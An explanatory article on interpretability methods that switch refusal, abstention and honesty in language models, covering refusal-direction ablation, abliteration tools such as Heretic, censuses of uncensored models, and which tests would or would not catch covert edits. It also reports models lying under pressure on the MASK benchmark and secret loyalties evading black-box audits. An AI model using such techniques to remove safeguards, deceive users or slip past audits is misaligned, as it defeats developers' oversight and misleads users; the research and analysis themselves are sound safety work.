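# Can interpretability tools that switch a model's honesty on and off be misused?

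## How a model's behaviour can be changed from the inside, and who could do it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the quantities inside a neural network represent and how they produce its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT or Claude, runs on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training. The developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the model produced a given answer. They have found that some broad behaviours, such as declining a request, depend to a surprising degree on a few simple quantities inside the model, and that changing those quantities changes the behaviour.

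*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes interpretability techniques as inherently dual-use, because the intervention that suppresses a harmful behaviour can induce it just as easily. A developer might use such a technique to make a model more candid, but someone else might use it to make the model less candid, perhaps without the people who rely on it noticing. How much this matters depends on what access the change requires, which tests would reveal it, and what the same person could already do by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) or prompting.

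### Activations, directions and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers share a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back:

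new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention part mostly moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on one token at a time and does much of the recall of facts. After any layer, the stream holds the token's starting values plus everything the layers so far have added. This additive design makes interventions easy, because if someone adds their own vector to the stream, the later layers process it like any other contribution.

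An activation of 2,560 numbers is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. The projection of an activation onto a direction of length one is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and it measures how much of that direction the activation contains. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store many concepts as directions, so a larger projection means more of the concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list concepts that models store in more complicated shapes.

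Researchers look at directions because single neurons are hard to interpret. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model that has more concepts than dimensions stores the concepts as directions almost at right angles to each other, so each neuron is involved in representing many concepts.

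A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of features z, often four to eight times as long, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the decoder. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Each feature also has its own direction, along which they can push the model. The labels deserve some caution, since a feature with a clear meaning may play no causal part in what the model does next. Ready-made SAEs for several of Google's Gemma models and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are free to download, so an outsider need not train one.

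### Finding a direction by subtraction

The commonest way to find a direction needs no SAE. Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differ in one place only, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?". The second novel does not exist, so the model ought to say that it does not know. They ran the model on 64 such pairs, recorded the activation at the last token of each question, averaged each group and subtracted:

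r = average over unanswerable questions − average over answerable questions

Dividing r by its own length gives a unit vector d. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, leaving only their differences, including any the experimenter did not intend, which is why the matching matters. When Itai and colleagues built the two groups from unrelated datasets instead, the resulting directions had a smaller effect on the model's behaviour.

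In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had earlier used the same subtraction on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The subtraction yields a different vector for every layer and token position, so they computed them all and kept the one that worked best on a further set of prompts. The procedure takes a few hundred prompts and no training. However, Barez and colleagues point out that besides this direction, a model may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has yet identified.

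### Steering, ablation and weight orthogonalisation

A unit direction d can be used in three ways. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the activation x have only two numbers, with x = (2, 5) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of x on d is 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.2.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x' = x + a·d

With a = 3, the result is (2 + 1.8, 5 + 2.4) = (3.8, 7.4), and the projection rises from 5.2 to 8.2. A negative value of a lowers the projection.

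Ablation removes the direction from the activation:

x' = x − (x·d)d

The part to remove is 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), which leaves (−1.12, 0.84). This has zero projection on d, so later layers receive no information along d. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation subtracts each activation's own component along d. For this particular x, steering with a = −5.2 would give the same result as ablation. For an activation whose projection was only 0.5, the same steering would push the projection past zero to −4.7.

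Weight orthogonalisation makes the ablation permanent by editing the weights. For every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, the edit is

W' = W − d dᵀW

Each column of W is a vector that the layer can add to the stream, and the formula ablates each column. A column equal to (2, 5) becomes (−1.12, 0.84), as before. Once no column has a component along d, no mixture of the columns can have one either. Arditi and colleagues show that this edit is mathematically equivalent to ablation during the run, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) adds that the two correspond to different threat models. Ablation during the run needs special software wherever the model operates, while an edited file carries the change to anyone who loads it.

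Steering is less reliable than the word "switch" suggests. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and found that its effect varies from one input to the next. Some behaviours hardly respond, and on some inputs steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Steering can also damage the text, which makes the alteration easy to notice. This happens when steering is strong, and Itai and colleagues found that interventions in the early layers often made the model's output collapse, for example into repeated words. They got their clearest results in the middle layers.

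### Refusal, abstention, confidence and honesty

Suppose a user asks who wrote the invented novel. The model might reply that it cannot help with such requests. That would be a safety refusal, which is odd here because safety refusals are for harmful requests. It might reply that it does not know the book, which is abstention. It might name an author and add that it is about 60 per cent sure, which is its expressed confidence. The model is well calibrated if it is right about 60 per cent of the time when it expresses 60 per cent confidence. Or it might name an author without qualification while its internal state marks the book as unknown, which is a question of honesty, the match between the model's statements and what it internally represents as true.

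Abstention and safety refusal look much alike to a user, but Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguished them inside three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They extracted a direction for each behaviour and found the two only partly aligned. When they asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the model denied that any such person was on record if steered along the abstention direction, and declined to provide the information if steered along the refusal direction. When they subtracted the abstention direction, the models responded to between 72 and 100 per cent of harmful requests instead of declining them. Removing the direction's overlap with refusal before subtracting it weakened this side effect in two of the three models but did not eliminate it in any.

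Other work finds more overlap between the two behaviours. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that they share a dominant direction, although the direction extracted from safety refusals transfers to "I don't know" answers better than the reverse. Itai and colleagues likewise found that steering for one cause of abstention changed the others. These studies agree that there is an overlap, and their disagreement about its size may be partly due to the different prompts they used to build their directions. Somebody who suppressed abstention in a model with this overlap would therefore risk also weakening its safety refusals, which developers routinely test for.

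Truthfulness differs from honesty because it depends only on whether a statement is true, not on what the model represents internally. A model that repeats a popular myth it learned in training is untruthful but honest, while one that has the correct fact and states something else is dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first gave each model a prompt with a reason to lie about some fact, for instance while writing a press statement, and then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms to establish the model's belief. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts.

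Among the 30 models tested with MASK, all from early 2025 or before, the best-known ones often lied under pressure, and none of these was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A high accuracy score is therefore poor evidence of honesty, and a loss of honesty need not show up as a loss of accuracy. MASK infers a model's beliefs from its answers to neutral prompts, without examining its internal workings. If an alteration changed those answers too, MASK would record a lie as a false belief.

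### Who could make the change, and who would be deceived

Steering, ablation and weight orthogonalisation all require control over the model's weights or the software that runs it. A customer who uses the model through a chat window or a programming interface controls neither and can only prompt it.

| Actor | Access | Who would be deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of the developer | The weights, or the serving system that runs the model for customers | Customers, and colleagues and auditors who believe the approved model is running |
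| Outside intruder | Whatever part of those systems the break-in reaches | The company and its customers |
| Supplier of a component | The part supplied, such as a steering vector, an SAE or a model file | The developer who installs it, then that developer's users |
| Thief of weights | A full private copy, with no control over the original | Nobody, unless the altered copy reaches other people |
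| Anyone with an open-weight model | A full copy, openly obtained | Nobody in private use; later users if the person passes the altered copy off as unaltered |

The last column separates misuse, in which people knowingly alter a model for their own purposes, from sabotage, in which someone secretly alters a model that other people rely on. A person who misuses a downloaded model by removing its refusals and writing propaganda with it may harm others, but is not deceived about the model. The same edit can be either misuse or sabotage, depending on whose model it is and what its users know.

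In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret or unauthorised changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use "model sabotage" only for attacks that degrade a model's capabilities, and "model subversion" for attacks that make the model work for the attacker. Both are sabotage in the wider sense. Their list of likely attackers includes insiders, states, terrorist organisations and AI agents with goals of their own. However, they consider poisoned training data the main route and give other routes lower priority, which is a reason not to assume that a determined saboteur would use interpretability first.

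Stealing a model's weights mainly lets the thief misuse a private copy. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, examined how companies could protect their weights and concluded that a thief who has them can readily run the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief would also need only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. Changes to the stolen copy don't affect the original, which the company's customers continue to use. To harm those customers, the thief would have to get an altered copy to them, for example by publishing it under a trusted name or by breaking in again and replacing the company's own file. RAND analysed only the theft and copying of weights, not how to protect a model from unauthorised changes.

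### What "undetectable" means

No alteration is undetectable in general. It can only escape a particular test, and the usual tests look at quite different things.

An accuracy benchmark measures the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. Banerjee and Aarne think such tests would expose degraded capabilities fairly easily, and that standard evaluations would expose a blanket political bias. But a benchmark that scores only right and wrong answers does not measure how sure the model sounded, or whether it would lie when it had a reason to.

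Users quickly complain about garbled text and needless refusals, but their complaints are a weak check on false answers, because users can recognise a false answer only if they already know the facts or look them up.

Weight orthogonalisation can be detected by comparing the model's weights with a trusted original, usually by computing a short digital fingerprint of each, because even a small edit changes the fingerprint. Comparing weight files can't detect steering during the run, which leaves the weights unchanged. The check also needs an original to compare with. Volunteers have altered and republished many open-weight models, and for these a mismatch is expected and doesn't show what the alteration does.

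Inspecting activations means measuring the model's internal quantities while it runs. In the two-number example, ablation changes a projection of 5.2 to exactly zero, and would do so on every token, which would be unusual. Steering changes it to 8.2, and whether that stands out depends on the projection's natural range, meaning the values it takes on ordinary inputs without intervention. The inspector needs access to the model's internals and some idea of which directions to examine. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into a clean result, since an analysis that finds no mechanism for deception rules one out only in the part of the model it covered.

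A claim that a change to a model escapes notice is incomplete unless it names the test used. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper on models that covertly serve one person or state, reports that people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models in a form that evades black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only prompts and answers. This result doesn't show whether an auditor with access to the weights would find them.

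## The refusal direction and the spread of models that no longer refuse

The best-documented switch inside language models controls whether they refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in each of the 13 open-weight chat models they examined. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Refusal is different from honesty, but removing it also made the models slightly less truthful. Within two years, thousands of models that no longer refuse were free to download.

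### Finding and testing the direction

The harmful instructions came from four published collections of requests that a model ought to decline, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. The candidate directions came from the few tokens between the user's instruction and the start of the model's answer. Arditi and colleagues then tested each candidate on 32 more prompts of each kind. A good candidate had to lower refusal of harmful requests when ablated and cause refusal of harmless ones when added. Ablating it also had to leave the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

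They excluded the last fifth of the layers from the search, because a direction there might only block particular words, such as the "I" of "I cannot", without affecting whatever leads the model to refuse. In Llama 3 8B, the selected direction came from a little over a third of the way through the network. Selecting the direction took about an hour for the largest models.

They ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token, then gave each model 100 harmful instructions. They measured the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful text, classified as safe. In Llama 3 8B, refusals fell from 95 to 1 per cent and safe answers from 97 to 15 per cent. The two scores differ because a model can stop refusing without producing harmful text. For example, when they asked an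 edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, its answer opened with an offer to help but went on to explain that the Earth is round.

Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

The results of the permanent version of the change, weight orthogonalisation, varied more between models on a second set of 159 harmful requests. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79 per cent of them, but the edited Llama 2 7B to only 23 per cent. Llama 2 ran with its default system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to avoid harmful content. Without that prompt, it gave harmful answers to 80 per cent. Anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for misuse. Editing a model with 70 billion weights cost less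 than five dollars in computing.

### What the edit does to truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues also ran the original and edited models on standard benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for six of the 13 models. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly because of myths, stereotypes or conspiracy theories.

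| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.8 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | −6.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Yi 6B | −0.6 | −1.6 | −5.9 |

Across all 13 models, MMLU scores fell by about half a point on average. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. Each fall is small, but if the edit had no effect on truthfulness, the chance of all 13 scores falling would be about 1 in 8,000.

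The likely reason is that many TruthfulQA questions resemble the requests that models learn to refuse. For example, one question is why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B replied that there is no conclusive evidence for this. The edited model called it "the eternal question" and said there was no definitive proof, but then listed motives the government might have for hiding the truth. It had become less likely to contradict a false premise. The edited models probably lost little of their knowledge, since their MMLU scores barely changed, but TruthfulQA can't show whether they had also become less honest.

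Other researchers had already seen TruthfulQA scores fall when a model's safety training was fine-tuned away, so the loss is not specific to editing directions. But part of it depends on how one finds the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) replaced the subtraction with a search by gradient descent, the method also used to train models. Their search penalised any direction whose removal changed the answers to harmless prompts. On seven models, most of them newer than those of 2024, ablating the subtracted direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while ablating the optimised one lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 and removed refusal about equally well. The subtracted direction apparently includes something besides refusal that helps the model resist falsehoods, though ablating the optimised direction still reduced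 truthfulness somewhat.

The side effects of removing refusal extend to tasks where there is nothing to refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model predict whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall over the following week. The test covered 18 weeks, with five repetitions. Across 10,800 decisions, neither original model ever refused. Copies with refusal removed predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

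The models also had to write one true sentence against their own decision. Words expressing uncertainty in that sentence fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Expressed confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by only 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. No model predicted the market with any skill, so Qwen's added confidence had no basis. The optimism result is the most reliable of these, because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance, whereas he settled the list of uncertainty words only after the run.

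Ablating the refusal direction seems to make models more forthcoming in one respect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and tested whether the model reported an insertion. Five models became better at telling real insertions from control trials without one when the refusal direction was ablated. Each model's largest improvement was between 15 and 58 percentage points, and ablating a random direction did not help in most settings. Training a model to refuse may therefore also make it reluctant to report true things about itself.

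These changes are unintended and don't all go in the same direction, so removing a model's refusals would give little control to someone who wanted it to mislead people on a particular subject. The results matter more for people who download such a model believing that only its refusals were removed, since the general benchmarks they are likely to consult would barely show the other changes.

### More than one direction

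Wollschläger and colleagues later found that a model can have more than one direction that controls refusal. They identified "cones" of refusal directions, which are sets of directions at right angles to each other such that any mixture of them in positive amounts also controls refusal. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, and in the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

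Two refusal directions can be at right angles without being separate mechanisms. When researchers removed one of two such directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore searched for directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than removing the original direction.

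In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some kinds concern harm, while others concern requests that leave out necessary information, have no determinate answer, or ask for something the model cannot do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet steering strongly along almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The wording of the refusals varied, from moral objections to brief expressions of confusion.

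Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing the safety direction made refusal of harmful requests collapse, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. Declining those requests is close to abstention, so a model that has lost its safety refusals may keep much of its ability to say it cannot answer. This fits the partial overlap that Lim and colleagues measured between the two behaviours.

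How much ablation reduces refusal depends heavily on the test prompts, though. On a pooled set of prompts that the models had refused, ablating the safety direction turned only 2 to 14 per cent of the refusals into answers, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of refusal. Ablating a direction built from all 11 kinds of refusal turned 70 to 87 per cent into answers. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds share a common core but that each also has features of its own.

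The refusal direction identified in 2024 now looks like the largest of several directions that control refusal. Removing it alone is therefore less thorough than it first appeared, but this offers limited protection because people can remove several directions at once or use methods that don't rely on directions.

### Abliteration and Heretic

Within months, hobbyists were using the edit, which they call abliteration. At first it required some knowledge of transformer internals. Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, reduced it to a single command. The program automatically tries many versions of the edit and looks for those that leave few refusals while barely changing the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts.

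Heretic reduces the expertise a user needs, but not the computing time. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that it took about 45 minutes to process a model that a simpler tool processed in two minutes. The simpler tools also changed benchmark scores less, with average losses of 0.1 to 0.3 points on GSM8K.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether newer models resist this treatment better than older ones. It compared five pairs of models, each with an earlier and a later release, on 972 harmful prompts that were not used to make the edits. Another model, WildGuard, judged which answers were refusals. The next table shows the percentage of prompts that the later release refused in each of the four pairs of larger models.

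| Model and release | Original | Best direction-based edit | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B, June 2025 | 73.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, December 2025 | 84.1 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 89.3 | 40.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 | 89.9 | 14.0 | 40.4 |

Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) is the default method in the current version of Heretic. It adjusts the weights until the model's internal response to harmful prompts resembles its response to harmless ones, while keeping its response to harmless prompts fixed. It does this without searching for a refusal direction.

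Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. After direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair refused anywhere from 1 percentage point less often to 37 points more often than the older one. The simplest edit, which is close to the 2024 method, failed completely on Gemma 4, which refused 90.1 per cent of the prompts afterwards. Some training methods enable a model to keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed, but Young did not establish whether the developers of these models had used any of them.

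These figures come from one automated search of 100 attempts, with a single ARA run for each model, and nobody has validated the judge on edited models. More persistent people reduce refusals further. One publicly downloadable edited copy of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4 per cent of the same prompts.

The ARA column matters most for judging what interpretability adds. ARA was the most effective method in the comparison on Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, and it does not use the discovery that refusal has a direction. That discovery made possible the first edits that removed refusal with little compute, and direction-based edits still did best on Qwen3.8, but people could now remove refusal without the discovery.

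Fine-tuning could already remove a model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful requests with harmful answers. This took ten minutes on one processor and reduced refusals to zero, compared with 1 per cent for ablation. Unlike fine-tuning, ablation didn't require collecting harmful answers first. The researchers judged that ablation makes it marginally easier to remove a model's safeguards but doesn't substantially change the risk of publishing weights.

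### How many of these models there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a census of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts a model as uncensored if someone has deliberately removed its safety refusals, by any method. The researchers searched with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that known producers had published. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates into categories. The census found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. It also found 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets.

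Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The census contains no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November, more than half of that month's output. Heretic's share stayed at about 54 per cent in early 2026.

Given those numbers, Heretic likely accounts for much of the growth, but probably not all of it. If 54 per cent of the 338 came from Heretic, the other methods were still producing about 155 a month, well above the earlier average. Some people who used Heretic would presumably have used another tool if Heretic had not existed, but we can't estimate how many from the census.

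An older study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a better view of the methods. It started from models and datasets of known status and trained a classifier to infer the status of others from their descriptions and ancestry. By July 2025 it had identified 11,598 uncensored models, of which 8,647 were compressed copies. Among the rest, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning on unsuitable data, 744 from merging models, and 548 from abliteration. Before Heretic, then, fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones by about three to one. The balance since then is less clear, because 21 per cent of the originals in the 10a Labs census have no indication of how they were made.

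Lin and colleagues also tested a small sample of models, 12 fine-tuned and 12 abliterated, on 55 harmful prompts. The fine-tuned models answered 78 per cent of the prompts, compared with 21 per cent for the models they were derived from. The abliterated models answered 68 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for theirs. By this measure, fine-tuning increased compliance at least as much as editing directions did.

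The two totals measure different things. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people had downloaded almost 20 million times, while 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had removed. 10a Labs counted repositories, so the same weights can appear more than once, and no person checked GPT-5's sorting for errors. Neither total measures how many people use the models or how much harm they have caused.

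Figures for applications are even less certain. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group, at 37 per cent, was general chatbots, while tools for computer security and for processing documents each made up 16 per cent. In the earlier study, two security specialists reviewed such programs by hand, found 229 that ran on uncensored models, and considered 14 of them, about 6 per cent, to be built for malicious services. The two teams searched at different times and used different criteria for what counted as malicious, so the true share of malicious programs is very uncertain.

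The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program that downloads and starts a model with one command, and notes that 43 per cent of the applications mention it. Heretic increased the supply of uncensored models, but there is little sign so far that a shortage of them had limited their use.

### Why this is mostly misuse, and what would make it sabotage

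Most people who download these models know that they no longer refuse. Producers put words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the names because users look for them, and both research teams found models by searching for such words. Any harm these users do with the models is therefore misuse.

People who use a product built on an uncensored model may not know which model it runs on, or even that the model is uncensored. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service that had renamed its two models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", which hid that both were publicly available uncensored models. Its customers knew that the content was unrestricted but not which model produced it. An office worker who reads summaries from a document-processing tool may not know that the programmer chose an uncensored model. Nobody has shown that the optimism Fafuła measured carries over to such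 work, but if it does, the summaries would be rosier than those the original model would have written.

Passing off an edited model as the original would be sabotage. It requires write access to a place that users trust, which is much harder to get than a copy of open weights. The searches behind both counts would probably miss such a substitution because a saboteur would not label the model uncensored, so the counts are no evidence about how often it happens.

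Removing refusal is a poor way to covertly make a model less truthful. Scores on accuracy benchmarks would barely change and people asking everyday questions might notice nothing, but a handful of harmful requests would reveal the edit, because the original model would decline them. Developers test refusal more routinely than almost any other safety behaviour. The edit would better suit a saboteur who wanted to embarrass a company or expose its customers to harmful material, provided that nobody repeated the tests once the edited model was in place.

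Compressed copies are harder to check because compression changes the numbers throughout the file, so the copy's fingerprint cannot match the one the developer published. Users have to trust whoever compressed it. According to 10a Labs, three accounts produced 52 per cent of all compressed uncensored models, and one of them has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary ones. A dishonest or hacked account of that size could distribute altered models to many people who had asked for the original, although 10a Labs reports no case of this.

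Discrepancies can arise by accident. One of the edited Gemma models that Fafuła downloaded came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model. The template garbled the instructions in every prompt, but the model still answered. Fafuła found the fault by comparing the edited model's prompts with the original's token by token, then discarded the edited model's results and retested it with the original model's template.

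## Features and neurons that make a model say "I don't know"

A model that no longer says "I don't know" is harder to spot than one that no longer refuses harmful requests, because its made-up answers look like its ordinary ones.

Accuracy benchmarks are badly suited to catching an alteration that makes a model invent answers instead of saying it doesn't know. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the other 30. If it is altered to invent answers to those 30, its wrong answers rise from 10 to up to 40, but its accuracy stays at 60 per cent, or rises slightly if some guesses are correct. Only a test that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions would show the difference.

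Researchers have found features, directions and even single neurons connected with a model saying "I don't know". Someone who controls the model's weights or the software that runs it can alter any of these, but how well this works depends heavily on whether they want the model to say it more often or less often.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had two Gemma 2 models complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the names in between.

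They then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by subtracting the percentage of known names on which it was active from the percentage of unknown names, or the reverse. A feature active on 70 per cent of unknown names and 10 per cent of known ones would score 60 points. To find features that work for names in general, they scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and ranked it by its lowest score. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers.

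In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, unknown-name features were active more often and known-name features less often, as expected.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. They added a vector, about twice as long as the activation it was added to, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. Without steering, the model abstained on some of the questions. Adding the unknown-name feature made it abstain on nearly all of them, and also made it claim not to know about a famous basketball player. When they orthogonalised the weights against the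 same feature's direction, abstention fell sharply.

The known-name feature had a weaker effect. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the unaltered model declined to answer, while the steered model made up facts about him. Over all 100 questions, however, steering with this feature lowered abstention only slightly. All the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

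The researchers also found a plausible mechanism for the effect. When a model recalls a fact about a person, certain attention components copy the fact from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced these components' attention to the name. The SAEs were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so chat training may have taught the model to abstain by reusing an existing signal.

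### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP layers with a more readable substitute that has 30 million features and is related to the sparse autoencoder. This let them trace which features strengthened or weakened which others for a given prompt.

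When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of such a sportsman. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" features further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, the model answers only when something switches off its default abstention.

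If so, artificially activating the "known answer" features should make the model invent answers, and it did. Promoting them made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations that occur without any tampering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name but had not learned which papers he wrote. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

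This evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan. To get interesting effects, the researchers generally had to intervene at strengths that were high compared with the features' activity on the original prompts, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

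### What happens within the natural range

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined this problem of strength using the two Gemma features that Ferrando and colleagues had published. They first repeated the published steering with the unknown-name feature, and abstention rose from 33.0 to 79.0 per cent on 400 new questions about unknown names.

This effect is large but smaller than the near-universal abstention in the original study. Much of the gap comes from how abstentions were scored. Ferrando and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases, and by that rule the steered model abstained on 92.3 per cent of the same 400 questions. Che and Li instead had a language model read each answer and count it as an abstention only if it contained no substantive answer. This judge agreed well with human labels on 574 answers that two people had also labelled, with a balanced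 accuracy of 0.94.

They then measured how much the steering had changed the feature's value. An SAE computes this value from an activation x as w·x + b, where w and b are fixed for each feature. Adding 400 times the feature's direction d therefore raises the value by 400 × (w·d). For this feature, w·d is about 0.2825, so the value rises by 113. At the last token of the name, the median value went from 4.8 to 117.8.

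Next, they set the feature to a chosen value at that one token and changed nothing else. They used 400 more questions, on which the feature's highest value without intervention was 31.7.

| Value of the unknown-name feature | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered (median 4.8) | 37.0 |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5 |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0 |

The natural value changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so the true effect may be zero. The extreme value raised abstention by 12.0 points, still much less than the 46 points from the published steering, probably because that steering also alters the tokens after the name.

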